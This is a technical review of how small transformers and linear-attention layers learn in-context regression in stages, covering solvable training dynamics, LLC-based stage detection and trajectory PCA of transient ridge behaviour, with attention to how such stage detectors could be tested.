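The merged layer multiplies two sets of trainable weights, *v* and *U*, so it is equivalent to a two-layer linear network. It also has only one output, and therefore only one mode to learn. Zhang and colleagues find that training can come to rest in just two kinds of place, where all the weights are zero or where the layer has fully solved the task. From small initial weights, the loss stays flat for a time of about

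$$t \approx \frac{\tau}{\lVert\Lambda^2\rVert}\ln\frac{1}{w_0}$$

and then drops once. Here *w*<sub>0</sub> is the initial size of a layer's weights, τ is the time constant of training, and ‖Λ²‖ is the square root of the sum of λ⁴ over the directions. With four directions of variance 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and an initial size of 0.01, the wait is about 24τ.

If all *D* directions have a variance of 1, there is an exact solution for very small initial weights. The layer's prediction at time *t* is σ(*t*) times the average of *y*<sub>n</sub>(*x*<sub>n</sub> · *x*<sub>q</sub>) over the context, with

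$$\sigma(t) = \frac{e^{2\sqrt{D}\,t/\tau}}{\left(1+\frac{1+D}{N}\right)\left(e^{2\sqrt{D}\,t/\tau}-1\right)+\sqrt{D}/w_0^2}$$

This is the same S-shaped curve as for a single mode in a deep linear network. With four dimensions, 31 pairs and an initial size of 0.01, the layer reaches half strength at about 2.4τ, and the rise from 10% to 90% takes about 1.1τ.

When the variances differ, the single drop can have a long tail. Once *v* has grown, the layer learns every direction at once, but the error along a direction with a variance of 0.1 shrinks tens of times more slowly than along one with a variance of 0.4. The tail has no plateau because there is no intermediate resting point, so a detector that marks the end of the tail as a boundary has detected only a slowdown.

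### Separate weights: one drop for each direction

Now suppose the layer keeps its key and query weights separate, and each head has a single key vector *k* and a single query vector *q*. The prediction becomes

$$\hat y = \sum_{i} v_i\,\left(\beta^{T}k_i\right)\left(q_i^{T}x_q\right), \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} y_n x_n$$

Each head can handle only one direction, so the layer needs at least as many heads as there are directions. With enough heads, it can compute everything the merged layer can.

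Training is very different, however. Zhang and colleagues find 2<sup>*D*</sup> functions at which training can come to rest, one for each subset of the *D* directions the layer could have learned. From small initial weights, the layer learns the directions one at a time, in order of variance, so it visits only *D* + 1 of these functions. With four directions, it visits five of the 16 and the loss drops four times. This is another case of saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

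During each drop, the key and query vectors of one head line up with the next principal direction and grow, while the other heads barely change. Zhang and colleagues propose, based on simulations and partial derivations, that the value, key and query weights in the growing head all have about the same size, *v*. The full set of equations then reduces to one:

$$\tau\frac{dv}{dt} = \lambda^2v^2 - \lambda^3c\,v^5$$

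Growth stops when *v*³ = 1/(λ*c*). While *v* is small, the first term dominates. From a starting size *v*<sub>0</sub>, the wait is about τ/(λ²*v*<sub>0</sub>), so halving the variance makes it four times longer.

Making the initial weights ten times smaller makes the wait ten times longer, as in a deep linear network whose three layers all start with small weights. In the merged layer, the same change adds only a fixed delay.

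The equation is exact if each head starts aligned with its own direction. The table gives the resulting times for the four variances that Zhang and colleagues used in their simulations, with 31 pairs per list and a starting size of 0.01.

| Variance learned | Half strength (in units of τ) | Length of 10-to-90% rise | Loss after the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 621 | 10 | 0.64 |
| 0.3 | 1,105 | 16 | 0.38 |
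| 0.2 | 2,487 | 31 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 9,956 | 103 | 0.14 |

The rises are so short compared with the waits that nobody could reasonably merge two of them. But the last drop is about 50 times less steep than the first, so a detector that ignores small peaks in the slope of the loss may still report only three boundaries.

In simulations from random initial weights, the loss settled at the predicted levels and the growth of the value weights closely followed the equation. How long each plateau lasts is harder to predict from a random start, because it depends strongly on the starting size of the head that happens to grow. The plateau losses don't depend on the starting weights, so a tester who uses random starts could define the true stage boundaries as the times when the loss moves from one calculated level to the next.

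### What the layer computes on each plateau

On the plateau after *m* drops, the layer performs principal component regression with *m* components. It projects the query onto the *m* directions of greatest variance, predicts *y* from that part and ignores the rest. With long lists, the prediction is

$$\hat y = w^{T}\sum_{d=1}^{m} e_d e_d^{T}x_q$$

where *e*<sub>d</sub> is the *d*th principal direction.

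In the earlier example, the first coordinate has the larger variance. Without the shrinkage for short lists, the layer would predict 0 on the first plateau and 3 on the second, where it uses only the first coordinate. After the second drop it would predict 7. The loss on each plateau is the sum of the variances along the directions the layer hasn't learned yet.

The tester can use this to label checkpoints without looking at the loss curve. For a query along the third principal direction, the layer should predict zero until the third drop in the loss. If a detector reports a boundary but the answers to these test queries stay the same afterwards, the layer's skill at the task hasn't changed.

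### The same task with a different number of stages

The merged and separate layers can train on identical data and end with the same function, but in the four-dimensional task, the loss drops once for the merged layer and four times for the separate layer. A tester therefore can't work out the true number of stages from the data or the finished network.

For the same reason, the two runs test a detector well. If it reports four boundaries in both, it may be detecting the four directions in the data instead of changes in the course of training. If it reports only one in both, it has missed three real drops.

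The merged layer learns all the directions together because they share one value weight. Once that weight has grown, it speeds up the learning of every direction. In the separate layer, each direction has its own head, whose weights have to grow from small values independently.

Heads with several key and query vectors fall in between. A head of rank *R* has *R* pairs of these vectors, which all share the head's value weight. The first direction in a head takes a long time to learn, but the others follow quickly. Zhang and colleagues simulated a task with eight directions and found long plateaus only when the number of learned directions was a multiple of *R*.

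| Rank of each head | Long plateaus in an eight-direction task |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 |
| 8 | 1 |

At rank 2, the loss still passes the other four calculated levels, pausing briefly or not at all at each. These shorter plateaus are harder to detect, so a tester could use the runs to measure how long a pause must be before a detector registers it.

A third way of writing the layer removes the plateaus altogether. Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, merge the key and query weights and also fix the value weights, which leaves one trainable matrix. Its flattened entries σ follow a linear equation:

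$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt} = -A\sigma + b$$

*A* and *b* depend only on the training data and the penalty on large weights. Each independent combination of weights approaches its final value exponentially, as in the single-layer network used as a null case for deep linear networks. The four-dimensional task can therefore have no stages if the prediction uses one set of trainable weights, one drop if it multiplies two sets, or four drops if it multiplies three.

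The number of true stages in a test run depends on the whole training procedure, including the optimiser. The optimiser *Muon* changes how gradient descent scales its updates to weight matrices. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) analyses an idealised version of it on the layer with separate weights and finds that all the heads learn at the same time. A tester who switches optimisers therefore can't reuse the true stages worked out for the old one.

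Large initial weights remove the plateaus from both layers, as they do in deep linear networks. Zhang and colleagues note that the initial weights used in practice often lie between the two extremes, and the loss curve then looks like a mixture of the exponential and S-shaped forms.

### A finite training set

Zhang and colleagues derive their equations for the average loss over all possible lists. Bai and Huang instead solve their model for a finite training set, so they can calculate both the training loss and the loss on new lists throughout training.

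The experiments used ten-dimensional inputs, 100 pairs per list, and training sets of either 10 or 100 lists, each list with its own task vector. The training loss fell quickly in both cases. With 10 lists, the layer memorised the training data and its loss on new lists rose, whereas with 100 lists that loss fell steadily. The curves from ordinary gradient descent closely matched the calculated ones.

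Bai and Huang describe a transition from memorisation to generalisation that occurs across separate runs as the number of training lists increases. A single run doesn't pass from one phase to the other. This is easy to miss when choosing a test case for a stage detector, which needs a transition over time.

Limited data may also weaken the contrast between merged and separate weights. *Spin glass model of in-context learning* (2024), an earlier paper from the same group, reports similar training dynamics for the two versions when there were fewer lists than the square of the input dimension. Neither version had trainable value weights, so the paper compared one set of weights with two, rather than two with three. Its result doesn't contradict those of Zhang and colleagues, but a tester should use plenty of training lists before relying on their stage counts.

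### Stages that come from the tasks

In the work of Zhang and colleagues, the stages come from differences in the variance of the inputs. In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead give the inputs equal variance in every direction and put the structure in the task vectors. They draw each task vector from one of two groups, which share some directions but not others.

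Their layer has a single head with full-size key and query matrices. If *g* is the strength of the key and query weights along one direction, and *s* is the variance of the task vectors along it, then

$$\tau\frac{dg}{dt} = s\,(1 - v g^2)\,v g$$

The shared directions have twice the variance of the others because both groups use them. So while the weights are small, the logarithm of *g* grows twice as fast along the shared directions. From a starting value of 0.001, the shared strengths reach about 0.8 when the others are still at about 0.03. By then the value weight *v* is large, and the other directions catch up quickly.

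Kwon and colleagues derive formulas for the length of both stages. With four shared directions, eight unshared ones, a starting size of 0.001 and a convergence tolerance of 0.001, the first stage takes about 2,900τ and the second between 30τ and 70τ. If every task vector came from a single group covering all 12 directions, training would take about 3,500τ. For very small initial weights, having two groups shortens training by at most about 17%.

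These formulas are less exact than the solution for merged weights. Kwon and colleagues derive them by assuming that a simple relationship between the two strengths holds until the layer has learned the shared directions. For the second stage, they have only upper and lower bounds on the time. The lower bound was close to the actual time in their simulations.

This is a hard case for a stage detector because one of the two known stages is at most about 2% as long as the other. If checkpoints are 100τ apart, both transitions may fall between the same two. The total loss may also appear to drop only once. Kwon and colleagues could tell the stages apart because they tested the layer separately on task vectors from the shared and unshared directions.

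### Approximations near saddle points

Other researchers analyse attention together with additional trainable layers, where they can't solve the whole training path. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) divides training into stages, each of which begins near a saddle point. Close to the saddle, a linear equation approximates the training well. If the initial weights have size ε, the approximation lasts for a time proportional to ln(1/ε), which is long enough to show the direction in which the weights leave the saddle.

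The first saddle has only one escape direction. The weights outside the key and query matrices grow along it, while the key and query weights stay near their initial size. The linear equation has no term that changes the key and query weights, because their gradients depend on products of other weights that are still small. *From Condensation to Rank Collapse* (2025) also describes a period in which the key and query weights stay small before they become active.

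A detector that monitors only the attention weights could therefore miss the first stage in such a network, even though the rest of the network has changed. The linear approximation predicts which weights should move first and roughly how the delay before they move depends on their initial size, but it doesn't give a full list of transition times like the one for linear attention.

Mainali and Teixeira (2025), whom Bai and Huang cite, give a closed-form solution for linear transformers on regression tasks in which each *y* is a vector. They also apply their theory to nonlinear transformers, for which the formulas are no longer exact.

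### Which predictions hold with a softmax

Zhang and colleagues repeated their main simulations with the softmax restored. The merged layer's loss again had one abrupt drop, while the loss of the layer with separate rank-one heads had several, with periods of much slower training between them. This is good evidence that the contrast doesn't depend on removing the softmax, although it comes from small layers trained on the same regression task.

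Their softmax results are loss curves, and they claim only that the loss drops in the same pattern as with linear attention. The curves don't show whether a softmax layer performs principal component regression between drops, or whether its heads align with the principal directions one at a time. The equation for the value weights doesn't apply to softmax attention.

Kwon and colleagues used a more realistic network, a six-layer transformer with the GPT-2 design. They trained it on an equal mixture of two tasks, ordinary linear regression with ten inputs and a sparse version that used only five of them. The loss left its plateau when the network learned the sparse task, and performance on the full task improved soon afterwards, so the order of the stages matched the theory. In another experiment, mixing two groups of tasks shortened the plateau, also as predicted.

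| Prediction | Linear attention | Softmax attention |
|---|---|---|
| One drop with merged weights | Seen | Seen |
| Several drops with separate rank-one heads | Seen | Seen |
| Loss on each plateau | Close match | No match claimed |
| Shared structure before individual structure | Seen | Seen in the GPT-2 model |
| Length of each stage | Close match in simulated equations | No match claimed |

The softmax experiments thus support the number and order of the drops, but they don't provide transition times that a tester could use as ground truth. Theoretical work on softmax attention often simplifies the weights. For example, *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) also merges the key and query matrices, which could remove the stages a detector is supposed to find.

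### A test that nobody seems to have run

No published study appears to have scored a stage detector on any of these models. The simulations test the theory by comparing its calculated curves with those of trained networks, and people identified the drops by eye.

The test would take little compute, since Kwon and colleagues trained their linear attention layer on a laptop. With the four variances in the earlier table and aligned initial weights, a run of slightly more than 10,000τ covers all four transitions. The closest two are 484τ apart, so about 200 evenly spaced checkpoints would be enough to separate them. That spacing would be far too coarse for the merged layer, whose only drop comes at about 24τ, before the second checkpoint. A fair comparison would set the spacing separately for each run. Otherwise, the detector could miss the merged layer's drop just because no checkpoint was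 saved during it.

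## A regression transformer divided into stages by its local learning coefficient

Hoogland and colleagues used the local learning coefficient (LLC) to divide the training of a more realistic regression transformer into stages. The network is small, with 51,717 parameters and two layers of four attention heads each, but it has parts that linear attention lacks, including the softmax and layer normalisation, which rescales the network's activations.

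Theory gives the best possible predictions for this network's task, but not the path training takes to reach them. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) describes critical gaps in what researchers know about how multi-head softmax transformers learn such tasks. A tester can therefore compare a checkpoint's predictions with the best possible ones, but has no calculated times to check the stage boundaries against.

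### What the best predictor can achieve

Each list has eight (*x*, *y*) pairs, and the network predicts every *y* from its *x* and the pairs before it. Each *x* and each hidden task vector has four entries drawn from a standard Gaussian, and each *y* includes noise with a variance of 0.125.

A network that ignores the earlier pairs can do no better than predict zero, which gives an average squared error of 4 + 0.125 = 4.125. Each earlier pair reveals at most one direction of the task vector, and each unknown direction adds 1 to the error. The error is therefore at least 3.125 after one pair, 2.125 after two, 1.125 after three and 0.125 after four or more. The loss averages the error over the eight predictions, so it can't fall below 1.375. The best achievable loss is somewhat higher because of the noise. Ridge regression, a version of least squares that shrinks the estimated task vector towards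 zero, achieves it.

### How the detector finds a boundary

The detector looks for plateaus in the LLC curve:

1. Save 190 checkpoints from a run of 500,000 steps, of which 100 are evenly spaced and 90 are spaced logarithmically.
2. Estimate the LLC at each checkpoint by random sampling, with ten chains of 5,000 steps, and discard the first 1,000 steps of each chain.
3. Fit a Gaussian process, which draws a smooth curve through the noisy estimates.
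4. Calculate the slope of that curve against the logarithm of the training step.
5. Mark a boundary wherever the slope is zero, or wherever it is within a chosen tolerance of zero and flatter than at neighbouring points.

The estimates take 9.5 million sampling steps in total, 19 times the number of steps in the training run.

The last rule covers two kinds of boundary. At a peak or trough of the curve, the slope has to pass through zero. During a pause in a longer rise or fall, the slope may only come close to zero, so whether the pause counts as a boundary depends on the tolerance.

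Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries depend on four choices: the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the tolerance, and whether to measure the slope against training steps or their logarithm. Once the user has made these choices, running the program requires no further judgement.

The choice of time axis matters mainly for pauses, where the slope may be only near zero, because a slope of exactly zero is zero on either axis. If the LLC rises by 10 per unit of log time, it rises by 0.01 per step at step 1,000 but only 0.00003 per step at step 320,000. A single tolerance for the slope per step could therefore count almost everything late in training as a plateau.

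The team also reset the random number generator before each estimate, so every checkpoint received the same sequence of noise. This made the curve smoother, mostly late in training. But neighbouring checkpoints then share much of the same random error, so the curve can be smooth without being accurate.

### What the sampler settings measure

The user must also choose the sampler's settings. The team searched a grid of step sizes, temperatures and localisation strengths at the end of training, then checked their choice on some earlier checkpoints. They wanted the weakest localisation that still stopped the chains from escaping to a better solution.

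They used an inverse temperature of *n*β = 66.7. The usual rule would give about 75,600 for their dataset of roughly a million examples, but that value would have required much smaller sampling steps. With the lower value, their sampler accepts much larger increases in loss and measures the landscape on a coarser scale.

These settings reduce the artefact that can turn an LLC curve into an inverted loss curve. In the earlier example of a single-layer network with one weight, they would change the estimate at *w* = 0.9 from −723 to about −0.2. This may partly explain why the team got stable estimates throughout training, even though the LLC is undefined away from a minimum. They call the lack of a theory for such estimates an open problem.

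The drawback is that the estimate now depends on how steep the loss is, whereas the true LLC doesn't. For a loss of *aw*², perfect sampling with their update rule and a localisation of γ = 13.3 gives

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{n\beta a}{n\beta a+\gamma/4}$$

| Loss | True LLC | Estimate at *n*β = 66.7 | Estimate at *n*β = 75,600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w*² | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 0.1*w*² | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
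| 0.01*w*² | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.50 |

A fall in the estimated LLC could therefore mean that the network has become more degenerate, or only that the loss has become less steep in many directions. Either would be a real change in the network and could mark a stage, but the theory linking stages to degeneracy applies only if the true LLC has changed.

### Five stages

The detector found four boundaries, which divide the run into five stages.

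| Stage | Steps | Estimated LLC | End of the stage | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 0 to 1,000 | Rises | Pause | Predictions shrink towards zero |
| LR2 | 1,000 to 40,000 | Rises | Peak | The network learns to use earlier pairs |
| LR3 | 40,000 to 126,000 | Falls | Pause | Accuracy drops on unusually large inputs |
| LR4 | 126,000 to 320,000 | Falls | Trough | Normalisation weights collapse in more layers |
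| LR5 | 320,000 to 500,000 | Almost flat | End of run | None found |

**LR1.** The mean square of the network's predictions fell to a minimum of 0.1 just after the first boundary, compared with 4.125 for the true values. The network was predicting values close to zero, which is the best prediction it could make without using the earlier pairs.

A further experiment suggests that the network learns the average task and doesn't merely shrink its output. If the training tasks come from a fixed list, the best prediction without context uses the average task vector, which is not exactly zero. With 16 tasks, it differs from zero by about 0.25 in mean square. The team trained networks on lists of between 16 and about a million tasks, and every network's predictions were closer to the average-task prediction than to zero. However, these runs used a higher learning rate and accidentally lacked one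 weight matrix.

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, found something similar in shallow transformers trained on algorithmic tasks. These networks often develop a partial solution while the loss is flat, before it drops sharply. The tasks were different, so this result supports the general pattern but not the boundary at step 1,000.

**LR2.** The team measured in-context learning as the loss on a later prediction minus the loss on an earlier one. For the first and fourth predictions, this score can't go below −3, because the lowest possible error is 4.125 on the first and 1.125 on the fourth. The score fell during the first half of LR2, so the network had begun to use the context. At first, its later predictions got worse while its early ones improved.

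During stages LR3 and LR4, the network continued to improve on typical lists but got worse on lists with unusually large inputs. Such inputs are extremely rare in training, so getting worse on them barely raises the training loss.

Meanwhile, many of the weights in the final layer normalisation went to zero. Each of these weights multiplies one of 64 activations just before the network computes its output, so a weight of zero removes that activation from the calculation. The network ended up computing its prediction from a handful of the 64. In LR4, weights in earlier normalisation layers also went to zero. The team used no weight decay or dropout, the usual techniques for keeping a network simple, so the collapse of these weights must have come from the network, the data or the optimiser.

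**LR5.** Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in this stage, but they don't claim their list of changes is complete. The estimated LLC rose by 3.56, which may be noise, since repeated estimates at the same checkpoint had an average standard deviation of 4.2.

### Do the changes happen at the boundaries?

The boundaries found by a stage detector should fall near the points where changes start or stop, since it isn't enough for something to change during each stage. Hoogland and colleagues say that the stages "roughly coincided" with changes in structure and behaviour, and their appendix gives some specific times that allow a closer check.

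| Step | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|
| 4,000 | Predictions for inputs of unusual size stop shrinking and start to recover |
| 23,000 | Later predictions in a list stop improving, and those for extremely large inputs start moving towards zero |
| 75,000 to 80,000 | Predictions for extremely large inputs start moving away from zero again |
| 130,000 | This movement ends |

Only the last of these changes is close to a detected boundary, the one at 126,000. The changes at 4,000 and 23,000 both fall inside LR2, and the team suggests they may mark substages.

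The structural changes also cross the stage boundaries. The earlier normalisation layers began to change halfway through LR2, and the final normalisation weights began to collapse near its end. Some attention heads gradually came to attend to the same positions regardless of the list's content. Hoogland and colleagues report that the timing of this change closely matches the stages.

With so many measurements, some will change near a boundary by chance. A change at a random time, uniform on a logarithmic scale between steps 100 and 500,000, would fall within a factor of 1.25 of one of the four boundaries about 21% of the time. About two in ten unrelated changes would therefore seem to support the detector. The team could have guarded against this by choosing the measurements and the tolerance before looking at the LLC curve.

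The loss curve clearly shows the boundaries at 1,000 and 40,000. An earlier post about this work, *stagewise development in neural networks*, emphasised that many stages are "hidden" from the loss, but in this network only the boundaries at 126,000 and 320,000 could be hidden. These two also have the weakest support. LR3 and LR4 share their two main changes, and the boundary between them is a pause, so it depends on the tolerance. The boundary at 320,000 is a trough followed by a rise that may be noise.

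### Other seeds and the Hessian

The team repeated the training with five random seeds, each giving the network different initial weights and batches of data. The detector found the same five stages every time, with very little variation between runs, so the stages don't depend on one particular set of initial weights.

However, all five runs used the same learning-rate schedule, in which the rate rose for the first 250,000 steps and then fell until the end. The falling rate may be why little happened in LR5. No boundary falls at 250,000 steps, so the detector is not simply marking the point where the rate starts to fall. But the schedule could still determine when the stages occur, because it affects how fast the network learns. Training with a constant learning rate would show which boundaries appear without the schedule.

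The team also compared the LLC with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves around a point. They tracked its trace, the sum of the curvature in all directions, and its largest eigenvalue, the greatest curvature in any direction. Both measures rose with the LLC early in LR2, but began to fall at about step 20,000 while the LLC was still rising. During LR3 the LLC and the curvature measures fell together until about step 120,000, when the curvature started to rise again.

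Hoogland and colleagues conclude that the Hessian missed three of the four boundaries. But the boundaries used for scoring came from the LLC, so this result shows that the two methods disagree, not which is right. If the true boundaries were the turning points in curvature, the LLC would have missed some of them.

The comparison also does not rule out a change in steepness as the cause of the falling LLC estimate. The trace and the largest eigenvalue depend mostly on the steepest directions. At the sampler's settings, a steep direction contributes nearly its full 0.5 to the LLC estimate even if its curvature halves, so the estimate responds mainly to gentler directions, which barely affect these two measures.

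### Why a falling LLC is surprising

The fall in the LLC estimate during LR3 and LR4 is the best evidence that the LLC curve contains information that the loss doesn't. The known artefact makes the estimate rise as the loss falls. The network kept improving on typical lists during these stages, so the artefact would have raised the estimate.

But theory doesn't predict the fall. Deep linear networks move towards more complex solutions, and in the examples calculated from Aoyagi's formula, learning another mode never lowered the LLC. The switches between solutions that Hoogland and colleagues use to motivate their method also raise the LLC.

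The free-energy formula offers a partial explanation, because a Bayesian learner choosing between two solutions with the same loss would prefer the one with the lower LLC. Hoogland and colleagues point out, however, that an ideal Bayesian learner would not have settled on the more complex solution first. Gradient descent could have settled on that solution, but that doesn't explain why it would later move to the simpler one.

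They suggest that the collapses leave some parameters with no effect on the output. For example, the network's first matrix converts each *x* and *y* into 64 activations and has five independent components. If it lost one and were followed by a plain matrix with 64 outputs, 64 parameters in the second matrix would no longer matter. Each unused parameter lowers the LLC by 0.5, so the total drop would be 32.

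The observed collapse is only partial. The weakest component still accounts for 2.9% of the variation in the activations, compared with roughly 24% for each of the others. A normalisation layer also sits between the two matrices. The weakest component shrank during LR2 as well, when the LLC was still rising, though the rise slowed at about the same time. The argument explains how a collapse could lower the LLC, but not how much of the observed drop the collapse caused.

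An experiment could test this by setting the nearly vanished weights to zero at the end of LR4 and estimating the LLC again. If the collapse explains the fall in the LLC estimate, neither the loss nor the estimate should change much. Restoring the weights to their earlier values should raise the estimate without much effect on the loss.

### How far this validates the detector

The first stage is the best validated, because the network's predictions matched an optimum that can be calculated without the LLC. But the calculation doesn't show when the network should reach that optimum, so the evidence supports the description of the stage more than the exact step at which it ends.

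The validation is weaker for the other stages. Any network that succeeds at this task would show the gain from context seen in LR2. For LR3 and LR4, the evidence is measurements that the same researchers chose, and no theory predicts when layer normalisation weights should collapse. The experiment therefore can't establish the detector's precision or recall.

Hoogland and colleagues call their results "suggestive evidence" of a link between degeneracy and development, and leave the question of whether one causes the other to future work. In the title of an earlier version, they wrote that degeneracy "drives" stagewise development, but they replaced "drives" with "and" in the 2025 revision. They expect the method to find only large changes, and they present the paper's two models, the regression transformer and a small language model, as case studies that may not represent other networks.

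*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) studies the same kind of task and again uses the LLC to measure complexity. It shares authors with the original paper, so it extends that work rather than independently replicating it.

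## Transient ridge regression: recovering two known solutions from training runs

In the main experiment of Hoogland and colleagues, every training sequence had a new task vector, so the network had one best solution to learn. If the task vectors come from a fixed list instead, there are two solutions worth learning, both with known formulas. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Liam Carroll, Jesse Hoogland and two colleagues trained transformers this way, then tested whether a general analysis of the checkpoints would reveal the two solutions without using the formulas.

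### Two ways to predict the next value

Each training sequence has 16 pairs (*x*, *y*), and each *x* has eight entries. The hidden task vector comes from a list of *M* vectors that the researchers drew from a Gaussian before training. To predict a *y*, a network can estimate the task vector from the earlier pairs and multiply the estimate by the new *x*.

The discrete minimum mean squared error predictor, or dMMSE, relies on the list. Its estimate is an average of the listed tasks *t*₁ to *t*<sub>M</sub>, with more weight on those that fit the earlier pairs:

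$$\hat t = \frac{\sum_{m} w_m t_m}{\sum_{m} w_m}, \qquad w_m = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - t_m^{T}x_j)^2\right)$$

Here σ² is the variance of the noise in *y*. The ridge predictor ignores the list and fits the task vector directly to the pairs, shrinking it slightly towards zero:

$$\hat t = (X^{T}X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^{T}Y$$

Each row of *X* is an earlier *x*, and *Y* contains the matching *y* values. dMMSE has the lowest possible average error on the listed tasks, and ridge has the lowest possible on new tasks drawn from the Gaussian.

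The two estimates can differ widely, as a small example shows. Suppose *x* is a single number, the listed tasks are 2 and −1, and the noise variance is 0.125, as in the experiment. The only pair so far is *x* = 1, *y* = 1. Task 2 predicts *y* = 2, an error of 1, so its weight is *e*⁻⁴, or 0.018. Task −1 predicts *y* = −1, an error of 2, so its weight is *e*⁻¹⁶, which is about 160,000 times smaller. The dMMSE estimate is therefore almost exactly 2, while the ridge estimate is 1/(1 + 0.125), or 0.89. If the next *x* is 3, dMMSE predicts 6 and ridge predicts 2.7.

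If the task came from the list, the dMMSE estimate is almost certainly right, and the noise in the first *y* was unusually large. If the task was drawn from the Gaussian, a value near 1 is much more likely. The next table gives the estimates for other values of *y*.

| *y* when *x* = 1 | dMMSE estimate | Ridge estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.78 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.89 |
| 0.6 | 1.75 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
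| −1 | −1.00 | −0.89 |

The ridge estimate changes in proportion to *y*, while the dMMSE estimate switches from one listed task to the other within a narrow range around 0.5.

### Ridge first, then dMMSE

For any finite list, dMMSE has a lower training loss than ridge. But *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) found that transformers trained on long enough lists behaved like ridge and could solve new tasks. With shorter lists, the network's predictions moved towards ridge early in training and then away from it. The step at which they were closest to ridge grew roughly as *M*<sup>0.47</sup>, so doubling the length of the list made this step come about 39% later.

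*In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal, 2023) described the same pattern in the loss on new tasks. With lists of 128 to 2,048 tasks, this loss fell until it matched ridge's and then rose. Panwar and colleagues called this "forgetting", and Carroll and colleagues call it transient ridge.

Carroll and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with 2.65 million parameters on 23 lists of 1 to 32,768 tasks each, and on an unlimited supply of tasks. Each longer list contained all the shorter ones. Every run started from the same initial weights and lasted 150,000 steps.

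| Tasks in list | Step with lowest loss on new tasks | Behaviour at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | dMMSE |
| 16 | 2,570 | dMMSE |
| 46 | 3,300 | dMMSE |
| 64 | 9,200 | dMMSE |
| 128 | 14,700 | dMMSE |
| 256 | 29,700 | Between the two |
| 512 | 34,400 | Ridge |
| Unlimited | 150,000 | Ridge |

Transient ridge was clearest for lists of 16 to 128 tasks. With very short lists, the network went almost straight to dMMSE. With 362 or more tasks, it approached ridge and stayed there.

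The number of tasks at which networks stop leaving the ridge solution also depends on the network. It was between 16,384 and 32,768 in the larger of the two main models that Raventós and colleagues used, and between 2,048 and 4,096 in the smaller one.

### Joint trajectory PCA

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. Researchers in molecular biology and neuroscience had already used it to study trajectories. Carroll and colleagues applied it to the outputs of all their training runs together:

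1. Generate 512 input sequences from a single task that is on every list.
2. Run a checkpoint on these sequences and record its 16 predictions for each one. The resulting 8,192 numbers make the checkpoint a point in a space with 8,192 dimensions.
3. Do the same for all 2,203 checkpoints of every run, and put the points in one table.
4. Subtract the average from each column and find the directions of greatest variation.
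5. Plot every checkpoint along the two leading directions, and join the checkpoints of each run in order.

The team analysed the runs together in a single PCA, rather than one per run, so the curves have the same axes and can be compared directly.

The team then calculated the outputs of ridge and each dMMSE predictor on the same 512 sequences and added them to the plot as points. These outputs were not in the table, so they did not affect the choice of axes.

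The second component tracked the difference between ridge and dMMSE. Runs with short lists went directly to their dMMSE points. With longer lists, the curves bent further towards ridge before turning back, and above the threshold they ended near ridge. The turn in the second component coincided with the lowest loss on new tasks, even though the PCA used only sequences from a listed task.

The first component followed the loss on the shared task, so it mostly measured how far training had progressed. It is a little like pseudotime, except that the researchers already knew the order of the checkpoints.

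The third, fourth and fifth predictions in each sequence contributed most to the second component. A rough calculation shows why dMMSE and ridge differ most at these positions. With typical inputs, each pair rules out about seven in eight of the wrong tasks on the list, so three pairs are usually enough for dMMSE to identify the right one out of 64. Those three pairs give ridge no information about five of the task vector's eight directions, which adds about 5 to its squared error. By the end of the sequence, ridge has enough pairs to estimate the whole task vector, so the two predictors nearly agree.

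### What the plot leaves out

The two plotted components explain 27.5% of the variance, a large share for two directions out of 8,192, but most of the variation lies outside the plot. The checkpoints' root-mean-square distance from the centre is about 52% as large in the plot as in the full space. Two checkpoints that coincide in the plot can therefore make quite different predictions.

Some of the missing variation probably comes from dMMSE, because each list has its own dMMSE predictor and two axes can't represent all their differences. Some also comes from different positions in the sequence. The third component depends mostly on the first two predictions, and the fourth mostly on later ones. With four components, the turn is especially sharp for the run with 128 tasks.

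Carroll and colleagues also measured each network's distance to the two predictors without reducing the data to two dimensions. These distances confirmed which networks ended near dMMSE and which came close to ridge on the way. This is better evidence than closeness in the plot, but it requires formulas for the solutions, and a researcher without them would have only the plot.

The results also depend on the choice of checkpoints. Combining linearly and logarithmically spaced checkpoints gave results similar to using the logarithmic ones alone, but the linear ones alone gave quite different curves. Linear spacing puts most of the points late in training, so more of the PCA axes capture late changes. The number of input sequences mattered less, since the curves were fairly stable with 16 or more.

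### A better test of recovery than of timing

The reference here is two complete functions that follow from the task, whereas Hoogland and colleagues chose measurements to support their stage boundaries. The second component could have tracked something unrelated to these functions, so the match is evidence that the method can recover structure.

PCA can put turns into the curves of random walks, so Carroll and colleagues trust the turn only because the loss on new tasks shows it too. Comparing runs with different task lists gives further evidence that the turn is real, because an artefact should not depend on the task list in the predicted way. With unlimited tasks, ridge is the best predictor in training as well, so training should not move the network away from it, and the network's curve did not turn away.

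The test doesn't show that PCA can identify an unknown solution. Without the formulas, a researcher would see some curves bend towards where others end, but would still have to find out what the networks compute there. The method also doesn't return stage boundaries, so its precision and recall can't be measured.

The timing has no known answer either. Each run's turning point is measured from its loss on new tasks, not calculated in advance. The turning points don't follow one simple rule. The turning step almost tripled when the list grew by 39%, from 46 to 64 tasks, but increased by only 60% when the list doubled from 64 to 128.

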